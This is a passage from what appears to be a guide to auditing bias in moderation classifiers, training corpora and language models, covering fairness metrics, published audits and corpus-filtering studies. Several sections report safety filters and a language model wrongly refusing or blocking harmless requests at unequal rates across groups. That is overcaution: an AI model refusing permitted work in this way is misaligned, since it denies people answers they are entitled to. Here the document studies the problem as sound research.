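The developers might try to satisfy everyone by equalising every measure in the table. They can't, because the two groups have different base rates: 20 percent of the comments about A are toxic, and 10 percent of those about B. If *b* is a group's base rate, *t* its true positive rate and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

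For group A, this gives 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57 percent. If the developers cut A's false positive rate to 5 percent, the same as B's, precision for A rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80 percent, while B's stays at 64 percent. The classifier now satisfies equalised odds, but a flag on a comment about B is less likely to be correct than one on a comment about A. To bring A's precision back down to 64 percent without missing more abuse, the classifier would have to flag 90 harmless comments about A instead of 40.

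The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Dividing precision by one minus precision gives

precision / (1 − precision) = (*t*/*f*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

If two groups have the same *t* and *f*, precision can differ between them only if their base rates differ. When the base rates do differ, a useful classifier will have different precision for each group unless it never flags a harmless comment, in which case precision is 100 percent for both.

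Demographic parity would cause a different problem by leaving A with less protection from abuse than B. To match B's flag rate, the classifier could flag only 125 comments about A. Even if all 125 were toxic, 75 of the 200 toxic comments about A would stay up. That is 37.5 percent, compared with 20 percent for B.

The same difficulty arises in real audits. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a study of how often language models refuse prompts that mention different groups, found that raw refusal rates could mislead because some groups appeared more often than others in the toxic test prompts. Counting only harmless prompts avoids this. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16.3 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those that mentioned Latinos.

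### Measures that need no threshold

Every figure so far depends on the forum's threshold. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that don't require choosing one. They worked at Jigsaw, whose customers set their own thresholds for Perspective. They started from AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

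Twelve invented scores are enough to show how the measures work.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| **About group A** | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| **All other comments (the "background")** | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

Across all 12 comments, the classifier puts 33 of the 36 toxic–harmless pairs in the right order, so its overall AUC is a respectable 0.92. Borkan and colleagues split this figure into comparisons that show where the mistakes are:

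- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments about A. Here it is 1, so the classifier can tell them apart. A low value would mean that it handles the group's comments poorly in general.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about A. Only six of the nine pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.67. A low value exposes false positives, because harmless comments about A outscore real abuse elsewhere.
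- **BNSP AUC** ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about A. It is 1 here. A low value would expose false negatives, because abuse of A would score below harmless comments elsewhere.

The forum can't solve this problem by changing its threshold. At 0.5, it classifies every background comment correctly but removes two of the three harmless comments about A. Any threshold high enough to keep all three would also leave up at least two of the three toxic background comments.

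These AUCs do not detect a shift in scores too small to put any pair in the wrong order, even though such a shift could still make a forum treat A worse at some thresholds. Borkan and colleagues therefore added two "average equality gaps". The first is one half minus the chance that a random toxic background comment outscores a random toxic comment about A. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither group tends to score higher. The second is the same measure for harmless comments. In the example both are 0.5, the maximum, because every comment about A outscores every background comment of the same kind.

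All five measures can still come out perfect when a group's scores have the same average as the background's but are more spread out. They also don't measure how many comments a forum is wrongly deleting. They suit a company that sells a classifier to many customers, but a forum that has chosen a threshold should measure its error rates at that threshold.

### Counterfactual score gaps

Counterfactual substitution, the swapping of group signals, shows whether the mention of a group itself changes a classifier's scores. If *s* is the classifier's score and each of *n* texts has one version for A and one for B, then

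average score gap = (1/*n*) × Σ [*s*(text *i* with A) − *s*(text *i* with B)]

If "I am a Muslim woman" scores 0.45 and "I am a Christian woman" scores 0.30, the pair adds 0.15 to the sum. The auditor needs to know only that both sentences should get the same score, not whether either is toxic.

Positive and negative gaps can cancel out. If naming A instead of B raises half the scores by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2, the average gap is zero although every score has changed, so it helps to average the absolute gaps as well. A gap in scores also may not affect anybody. If the threshold for removal is 0.7, both of the sentences above would stay up, whereas a pair that scored 0.72 and 0.68 would barely change the average, but one of its comments would be removed. The share of pairs for which the decision changes is easier to connect to a harm.

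### How the choice of formula changes the verdict

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, found 26 variants of these metrics in 146 papers and showed that 22 of them fit into three families. Each metric starts with a score for every group, such as its false positive rate, and the families differ in how they compare the groups. The difference matters when there are more than two groups. Suppose the forum also has a group C with the same figures as B, so that the false positive rates are 15, 5 and 5 percent.

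| Family | Comparison | Result for the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Average gap between every two groups | 6.7 points |
| Background | Average gap between each group and all groups together | 4.4 points |
| Multi-group | One calculation across all groups, such as the highest rate minus the lowest | 10 points |

An auditor who had promised to act on any gap above 5 points would act on two of these results but not the third. Some published formulas also add up the gaps without averaging them. One of these, the false positive equality difference, would give the forum 13.1 points, which is more than the gap between any two groups. This total tends to grow as the auditor adds groups. Czarnowska and colleagues point out that several later papers used only this metric and its counterpart for false negatives.

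The choice of the underlying score matters even more. Czarnowska and colleagues tested programs that label sentences as having positive or negative sentiment, using templates with identity terms for many groups. For "cis" (not transgender) people, one program showed a prominent gap in false negatives but none in false positives. A researcher who measured only false positives would have concluded that the program was fair to that group.

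Ratios can make tiny differences look alarming. Error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent have a ratio of 2, as do rates of 60 and 30 percent. Czarnowska and colleagues prefer differences for this reason. They recommend choosing at least one metric that uses decisions and one that uses scores, reporting every group separately, and publishing all the chosen metrics whether or not they show bias. Publishing them all matters most, because anyone with 26 metrics to choose from can probably find one that makes their classifier look fair.

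The best way to narrow the choice is to start from the harm.

| Harm | Measure to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A forum deletes harmless comments about a group | False positive rates at the forum's threshold | Needs trustworthy labels for what is harmless |
| A forum leaves up abuse of a group | False negative rates at the forum's threshold | Toxic comments may be rare, so the test set may contain few |
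| Moderators punish users because of a flag | Precision | Changes with the base rate even if the classifier doesn't |
| An employer's software denies a group interviews | Selection rates and the impact ratio, then false negative rates among qualified applicants | Selection rates alone don't show who was qualified |
| The mere mention of a group raises a text's score | Counterfactual score gap and share of changed decisions | Misses bias that works through topic or dialect |
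| A company sells one classifier to customers with different thresholds | Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC | Don't show how many people any one customer harms |

### An audit of five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) applied several of these metrics to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They had only black-box access and sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. They looked at texts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

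The texts came from four existing datasets. Civil Comments consists of long comments and HateXplain of short posts, and the abuse in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or threats. A language model wrote many of ToxiGen's sentences. The results for Civil Comments and SBIC show that the type of abuse matters.

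| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a much larger share of the implicit hate. The good results for Perspective and Amazon on Civil Comments probably overstate their performance. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, published that dataset, and Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) suspected in *Watching the Watchers*, a preliminary version of the audit, that Amazon had trained its service on it. The preliminary version covered four services. The later version is the better source for figures, because the "ROC AUC" column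 in the first contains several numbers that the second reports as accuracy. One of them is Amazon's 92.2 percent on Civil Comments, where its AUC was 97.4 percent.

Results differ widely between groups, which the overall figures don't show. ToxiGen supplied 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used "pinned" AUC. Borkan and colleagues had criticised this older measure because it changes with the share of toxic texts in each group, so Hartmann and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by giving each group equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the results can't show how often a flag would be right on a real forum, where most comments are harmless.

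They then swapped identity terms in about 35,000 sentences, using 34 pairs of neutral words. Terms for most minorities raised the score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. Terms for Latinos usually lowered it slightly. The gaps were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a sentence that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise.

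To find out why the services failed, Hartmann and colleagues hid words and used the change in score to estimate how much each word contributed to a mistake. Identity terms such as "gay" and "jews" often contributed to false positives, while cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" often contributed to false negatives. Two of the auditors also read about 2,000 of the mistakes. The wrongly flagged texts included plain descriptions of a group, replies that challenged hate speech, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

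### Two audits, two verdicts on the same companies

In the word-swapping test, OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found the opposite when they compared flag rates for four services on comments from Jigsaw's data and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, especially between sexual orientations, and Google's had the smallest.

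The two teams used different texts and may have tested different versions, but the choice of metric could produce this contradiction by itself. An indiscriminate classifier can do well when flag rates are compared between groups, because a service that flagged every comment would have no gap. Google's service flagged more than half of the harmless texts in both datasets in the table above. In Achara and Chhabra's test, its results were close to those of a program that flags comments at random, which they included as a reference point for perfect fairness. An accurate classifier will show a gap whenever a larger share of the comments about one group is toxic.

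Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this with a second metric, conditional statistical parity, which compares only comments that portray their groups similarly. OpenAI's service still did worst. But a comment can portray a group kindly and insult another user, so the comparison doesn't fully control for toxicity. Achara and Chhabra also found that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 could make a service look either more or less fair. These results don't show that Google's service is the fairest, and the false positive rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured are a better guide for someone whose comment was removed.

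### Filters for language models

Companies also use classifiers to block harmful requests before they reach a language model and harmful answers before they reach the user. A false positive may prevent someone from getting an answer or finishing a story. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, audited five such systems: the Google, OpenAI and Perspective services, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude instructed to act as a moderator. They used about 544,000 comments and other short texts, and 23,722 longer texts, most of them synopses of films and television episodes. Age ratings made the synopses easy to label, because the researchers assumed that a filter should not block the synopsis of a film rated suitable for 13-year-olds.

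Proebsting and colleagues divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate. In the longer texts, OpenAI's filter had its worst ratio for texts about men, at 5.05, while Claude's worst was 2.96, also for men. OpenAI's overall false positive rate was only 3 percent, so it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the harmless texts about men. Claude's overall rate was 8 percent, and it wrongly flagged about 25 percent. Claude therefore flagged more harmless texts and had a larger gap between the two rates, despite its lower ratio, which shows why Czarnowska and colleagues distrust ratios. Proebsting and colleagues defend them because they reveal disparities that would be hard to see in small numbers, which is reasonable as long as readers also see the rates.

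The result for men may be due more to the violent content of thrillers than to gender, since violence was the most common theme in the wrongly flagged synopses. Other patterns are harder to dismiss. All five systems tended to treat harmless texts about non-Christian religions more harshly than texts unrelated to those religions. The reasons given for flagging texts also followed stereotypes. Filters were more likely to flag texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for hate.

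Proebsting and colleagues also tried short template phrases in which only the identity term changed. OpenAI's filter made no mistakes for men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians or disabled people, but its false positive rate for LGBT terms was 3.59 times the overall rate. OpenAI had trained the filter on phrases of this kind, so its lack of mistakes for the other groups is weak evidence that it treats longer texts about them fairly.

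Unequal protection has received less attention. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sent models malicious requests that targeted different groups, and found that the models' safeguards refused requests targeting some groups more readily than others. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that, in African languages, specialised safety classifiers blocked more harmless requests and missed more harmful ones than general-purpose language models did.

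The most recent audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), examined reclaimed slurs, where the same word can be an insult or a sign of affection. It used 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The audit tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's filter, and four general-purpose models, most of which date from 2024. Agreement with the community's majority view was poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. It was worst for the slur against Black people, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59 percent of the time, and only two systems did better, both with extra definitions in their instructions.

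WildGuard, a safety classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every one of the reclaimed posts, whichever slur they contained. Its false positive rates for the three communities are therefore identical, and an auditor who looked only at the gap between them would find it perfectly fair. (Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, so social media posts are a harsh test.)

ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, works from a written policy that users can edit. When Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, ShieldGemma's score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. But the estimated chance of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, by an average of 0.06 compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so a forum that made this change would probably leave up more abuse. Chance and Chang could not steer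 Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard by editing a policy, so a forum that found the same failure in either filter would have to retrain or replace it.

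## Auditing a training corpus

Before a forum retrains its filter, it needs to know what was wrong with the old training data. Suppose 60 percent of the training comments containing "gay" were labeled "toxic", compared with 10 percent of the rest. The classifier probably learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. An auditor can find this imbalance by comparing the share of toxic labels among comments with and without the word, and should then have people reread a sample, since the labels may be biased too.

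A general language model learns mostly from unlabelled text, and from far more text than a classifier does. The usual source is Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that adds a new "snapshot" about once a month. Developers delete what they consider junk and train on the rest. The best-studied result is C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", which Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot. It has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody can read that much, so the auditor finds out where the texts came from, counts mentions of each group, measures which words appear near those mentions, and compares the corpus before and after each cleaning step.

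### Where the texts came from

Web pages rarely come with facts about their authors, so Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, started their audit of C4 with the web addresses. The largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so some of the English text was probably machine-translated. The researchers also looked up where 175,000 of the pages were hosted and found that 51.3 percent were in the United States. India had only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably understate how much Nigerians wrote, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia.

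A list of websites also gives some idea of who chose the texts. OpenWebText imitates the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1 percent of its web domains supplied 75 percent of its documents, with British and American news sites at the top. They cite a 2016 survey in which 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29.

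More text doesn't correct this kind of skew. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect corpora, warns that a collection from social media may favour young people in cities, and that without a record of its origins it represents a platform's users rather than a dialect's speakers. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a mainly Dutch collection, excludes Reddit and Common Crawl and uses heavily curated sources in the hope of reducing harmful bias. But curated sources have their own skews. Gururangan and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has never managed to correct the gender imbalance among its editors, and that it covers rural areas less well.

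### Counting groups, dialects and authors

Counting is easy when two groups write the same word differently. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and calculated, for each pair,

American share = American uses / (American uses + British uses)

They applied this to six corpora for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The average share of American spellings ranged from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a corpus of books. They also examined 21 datasets for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. All 21 favoured American forms, which made up 76 percent of the 28.9 million uses.

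Nayeem and Rafiei test these shares against an even split, which may not be fair. An auditor could instead use each group's share of English speakers, or check whether there is enough text for the model to work well for everyone. Dev and colleagues define erasure as a lack of adequate representation, and argue that measuring it means checking coverage instead of proportions. For example, even if most American surgeons are men, a corpus ought to mention some women surgeons.

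Dialects are harder to count. Dodge and colleagues ran a dialect detector on C4 and classified 97.8 percent of the documents as "White-aligned" English, 0.09 percent as Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07 percent as African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the share of African American English in major corpora at 0.007 to 0.18 percent. These figures are rough, since Deas and colleagues found that the same detector often mistakes lists of search terms for African American English. But even if the dialect's true share of C4 were ten times as high, it would be below 1 percent.

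The best large source of information about who wrote the text in a corpus is what people write about themselves. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl and paired each with another page from the same site. They used software to extract the website creators' interests, occupations and locations. They left out race and gender, which few people state on such pages and which software could easily get wrong.

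### Which words accompany which groups

A group can appear often and still appear mostly in stories about crime. The usual measure of such associations is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a group appear together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log₂ [*P*(word and group) / (*P*(word) × *P*(group))]

Each *P* is a share of the corpus's paragraphs. A PMI of zero means that the word and the group are unrelated, and each additional point doubles the ratio. Suppose that in a million paragraphs, "violent" appears in 20,000 and group A in 10,000. By chance they would share 200 paragraphs. If they share 600, the ratio is 3 and the PMI is about 1.6. Group B appears in 100,000 paragraphs and shares 4,000 with "violent", twice as many as chance would produce, so its PMI is 1. "Violent" appears in more paragraphs with B than with A, but its association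 with A is stronger.

PMI gives rare coincidences very high scores. A misspelling that occurs once, in one of 100 paragraphs about a small group, scores 13.3. Normalised PMI divides the score by −log₂ *P*(word and group), so the maximum is 1. The misspelling then scores 0.67, still well above the 0.15 for "violent" and group A, so an auditor still needs to set a minimum count.

Copied pages also distort the counts. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training corpus of Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates. One hostile page could therefore be counted hundreds of times. The auditor should calculate the association both with and without duplicates, because a model trained on the copies may learn from all of them.

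No version of the formula can distinguish "Muslims are violent" from "a violent attack on Muslims", and neither can counting positive and negative words. Dodge and colleagues counted such words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Of the words that expressed a sentiment, 73.2 percent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 percent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A figure for the whole corpus therefore depends on its mix of sources, so an auditor should also report the largest sources separately.

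### How a filter changes a group's share

Suppose a dialect makes up 10 percent of a crawl, and a filter keeps 60 percent of the documents in that dialect and 94 percent of all other documents.

| | Documents in the dialect | Other documents | Dialect's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the filter | 60 | 846 | 6.6% |
| After a second filter with the same rates | 36 | 795 | 4.3% |

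If *s* is the dialect's original share, and the filter keeps a proportion *k* of its documents and *m* of the others, then

new share = *sk* / [*sk* + (1 − *s*)*m*]

An auditor who has only the finished corpus sees that 60 of its 906 documents are in the dialect. The filter could have removed the dialect at a higher rate than other text, or it could have treated all text equally and the dialect made up only 6.6 percent of the crawl. In the first case the developer can repair the filter, but in the second somebody has to collect more text.

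Comparing the corpus before and after filtering gives an impact ratio of 0.60 / 0.94, or 0.64, so the filter fails the four-fifths rule. PMI also works here, with "removed" in place of the word. The filter removes 40 percent of the dialect's documents but only 9.4 percent of all documents, which gives a PMI of about 2.1. The auditor still has to read some of the 40 removed documents to judge whether they were worth keeping, because neither number measures that.

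### What real filters remove

The C4 corpus excludes every document that contains any word from a blocklist, which was originally written to keep obscenities out of search suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and got 395 million documents instead of 365 million. The filter had removed less than 8 percent of all documents, but it removed 42 percent of those classified as African American English and 32 percent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those classified as White-aligned English.

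Mentions of sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of the other identities tested, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31 percent belonged to clusters mainly about sex. Other clusters were about medicine, law or politics.

One of the other results could be used to defend the blocklist. Among the removed documents that the researchers read, only 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The dialect figures also depend on the unreliable detector. Spam full of search terms is likely to contain blocked words, so the 42 percent may overstate how much real African American English the blocklist removed.

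"Quality" filters delete much more text. GPT-3's developers used a classifier that favoured web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. They compared the average scores of 968 schools, out of a maximum of 1. Other things being equal, a school in an entirely urban county scored about 0.07 higher than one in an entirely rural county, and each doubling of local house prices added 0.01. Larger schools and those in better-educated areas also scored higher.

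These effects are small, and all the school characteristics together explained only 14 percent of the variation. Subject mattered far more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than one about food. The classifier also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it seems to measure how closely a text resembles certain kinds of writing more than it measures quality.

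Lucy and colleagues found similar preferences when they tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites. When they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a replica of GPT-3's filter removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. In a simulation that kept only the top-scoring tenth, 38 percent of news correspondents' pages remained. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations did slightly worse under all five quality classifiers and scoring models.

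CLD2, a filter meant only to select English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the pages that such filters scored low were partly in another language, but others were in English and contained many foreign names. Individuals' pages were kept more often than organisations' pages, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

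Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row, as in the second step of the invented example. All the websites in the study had already passed one test for English. Like an audit of a finished corpus, the study can't show whose pages were removed by that test, because those pages are missing from its data.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested how filtering affects mentions of people. They identified about 128,000 mentions in each of five samples from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and applied seven filters. Each of the five filters meant to catch harmful text removed at least as large a share of mentions of women as of mentions of men from the same part of the world. C4's blocklist, for example, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men, partly because it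 removes text about pornographic actors. Another word list flagged the phrase "married to".

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering a training corpus systematically makes women less visible, but the effect appears small in their own counts. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering, and a blocklist lowers that to about 21.2 percent. A quality filter trained to prefer OpenWebText raises it to about 24.7 percent, because it removes a larger share of men's mentions than of women's. Women's low share before filtering matters much more than any of these filters, although it is partly due to the method, which counts only people in databases that contain more men than women.

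In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report that C4's blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. But they calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Suppose the blocklist flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about group A and the other filters flag none, so its rate for A is 100 percent. If it flags 50 of 1,000 sentences about group B and the other filters flag a different 50, its rate for B is only 50 percent, although it flagged five times as many sentences about B. To compare how much text each group loses, an auditor has to divide by all the sentences that mention the group.

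Two student interns also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters and other safety systems disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the filters are wrong in general.

### Tools for searching a corpus

Reading a whole corpus every time somebody wants to count a phrase would be very slow, so *Infini-gram* (2024), a search engine for corpora of a trillion tokens or more, sorts the text in advance. For the text "the gay man met the gay woman", the engine lists the text as it reads from each word onwards and sorts the list alphabetically, which puts the two entries that begin with "gay" side by side. To count a phrase, it finds the first and last entries that begin with that phrase. By repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, it could find each one in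 roughly 40 steps, even with several trillion entries. A later version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), compresses the index so that computers with less memory can search larger corpora.

Elazar and colleagues built WIMBD (short for "What's In My Big Data?"), which combines search with counts across a whole corpus. They used it for sixteen analyses of ten corpora, including one of positive and negative language near demographic terms. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) made the 1.6-terabyte corpus behind the multilingual model BLOOM searchable by exact phrase and by near match. According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), auditors can start from WIMBD or infini-gram when indexing their own corpus.

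*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for long, distinctive passages of a model's answer in its training data and shows the documents that contain them. It takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens. If a model produces a stereotype, an auditor can check whether the same wording was in the corpus. This works only when the full training data is available, as it is for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

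Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces of code with renamed variables. It would probably miss a reworded stereotype in the same way.

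### Recording what is in a corpus

Good documentation saves the next auditor from repeating this work. In 2018, Gebru and others proposed datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. Bender and Friedman's data statements, from the same year, are specific to language data and record which varieties of a language a dataset contains and who its speakers and annotators were.

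These formats are practical for 5,000 labelled comments but harder to complete for a web crawl whose authors are unknown. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend documenting a crawled corpus on three levels: its websites, dates and places; the text it includes; and the text its makers excluded. The excluded text is the most useful level for a fairness audit and the hardest for anyone else to reconstruct. A useful entry for each filter would give its version and threshold, the number of documents from each group before and after filtering, and a sample of what it removed.

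Few developers publish details of how they filter pretraining data for harmful content. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora and found that the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention such filtering. Recent reports tend to use the standard templates but fill them with generic descriptions. In its report on the Gemma models, for example, Google says little more than that rules and classifiers removed "harmful or low-quality content".

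### Does the corpus predict the model?

People usually audit a corpus because they are worried about the model trained on it. Dodge and colleagues tested whether bias in C4 was reflected in UnifiedQA, a model trained partly on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab", as the words in C4 would suggest. But with only two groups, the corpus and the model had an even chance of ranking them in the same order by chance. Comparing the rankings of all 15 ethnicities in the test would have been more convincing, and Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link.

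Nayeem and Rafiei traced the preference for American English through more stages. American forms were more common in the data and usually took fewer tokens to represent, and all ten models they tested predicted them more easily. Models also used American English by default, and sometimes even when asked for British English. This consistency makes it likely that the data is at least partly responsible for the preference. Proving it would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of the two varieties.

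Changing the corpus can change a model. Stranisci and his co-authors cite Longpre and others, who found that removing toxic text from training data made models less likely to produce unsafe text but worse at recognising toxicity. An auditor who saw only that the corpus had become less toxic might have expected the models to improve in both respects.

In other cases the corpus is a poor guide to the model's behavior. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Researchers gave the model a person's occupation and education and asked for a story. When the model had to assign the person a gender, it overrepresented women relative to US employment figures, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Each stage of post-training increased the odds that it would choose a woman. Yet the data for supervised fine-tuning,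 the stage in which a model learns from example answers, had only 7.7 percent more female than male words. The researchers judged this difference too small to explain the change.

Post-training can also hide a bias without removing it. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research by Hofmann and others on models trained with human feedback. The models described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but judged people harshly when only their dialect suggested their race. Törnberg's experiments on hiring had a similar result. An auditor could not have predicted this difference by counting words in the pretraining corpus.

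*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) tested the common-sense prediction that further training on Basque, which has no grammatical gender, would make a model recommend jobs to men and women more equally. The paper compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version further trained on Basque. Latxa's recommendations were less equal, in one comparison by a factor of up to four. This is weak evidence about the effect of Basque text, however, because Latxa had already learned mostly from English and the researchers prompted it in English.

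An auditor can use a training corpus to decide what to test and to find filters that need repair, but has to test the model itself before reporting that the model is biased.

### When the corpus is secret

Most commercial developers don't let outsiders search their corpora. But the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. In the European Commission's template, companies list the main public datasets and the languages covered, and broadly describe licensed, user and synthetic data. For text they scraped from the web, they list the top 10 percent of domains by volume, though small companies can give a shorter list.

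An outsider can use that list to sample the same domains from Common Crawl and count dialects and associations there. The list may well cover most of the scraped text, since 1 percent of OpenWebText's domains supplied three quarters of its documents. But it leaves out the small websites where a minority dialect may be most common. The template also has no field for how many of each group's documents a filter removed.

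If a company has described its filter, outsiders can rebuild it and run it on texts whose authors they know something about, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the school newspapers. Otherwise, they can look for traces of the corpus in the model. Many companies publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and break up rare ones, so if one dialect's words are consistently split into more tokens, that dialect was probably rare in the text used to build the tokenizer. That text may differ from the model's training corpus.

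Some models also output the probability of each token. An auditor can compare these probabilities for matching sentences in two dialects, preferably sentences with the same number of tokens, as Nayeem and Rafiei did with American and British English. If the model consistently assigns lower probabilities to one dialect, its training corpus probably contained less of that dialect.

Neither test can show whether the dialect was missing from the crawl or a filter removed it. To find out, the auditor needs the company's counts from before and after each filter, which the company could supply without disclosing the text.

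## Auditing a language model that has many uses

A forum's filter makes one kind of decision, so an auditor can count how often it gets that decision wrong for each group. A general language model's decisions depend on what people use it for. The same model can screen job applicants, answer a shopper's question about a jacket and write a child's bedtime story. If it associates engineering with men, a woman might miss out on an interview or the child might learn a stereotype, but the shopper would probably never notice.

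*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) distinguishes model audits, which examine what a language model can and can't do, from application audits, which examine a product built on one. An application audit tests conditions closer to those in which people could be harmed, but a developer can't run one for every product its customers might build. Developers and researchers therefore rely heavily on general tests, hoping that a model that does well on them will also treat people fairly in use.

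### Associations inside the model

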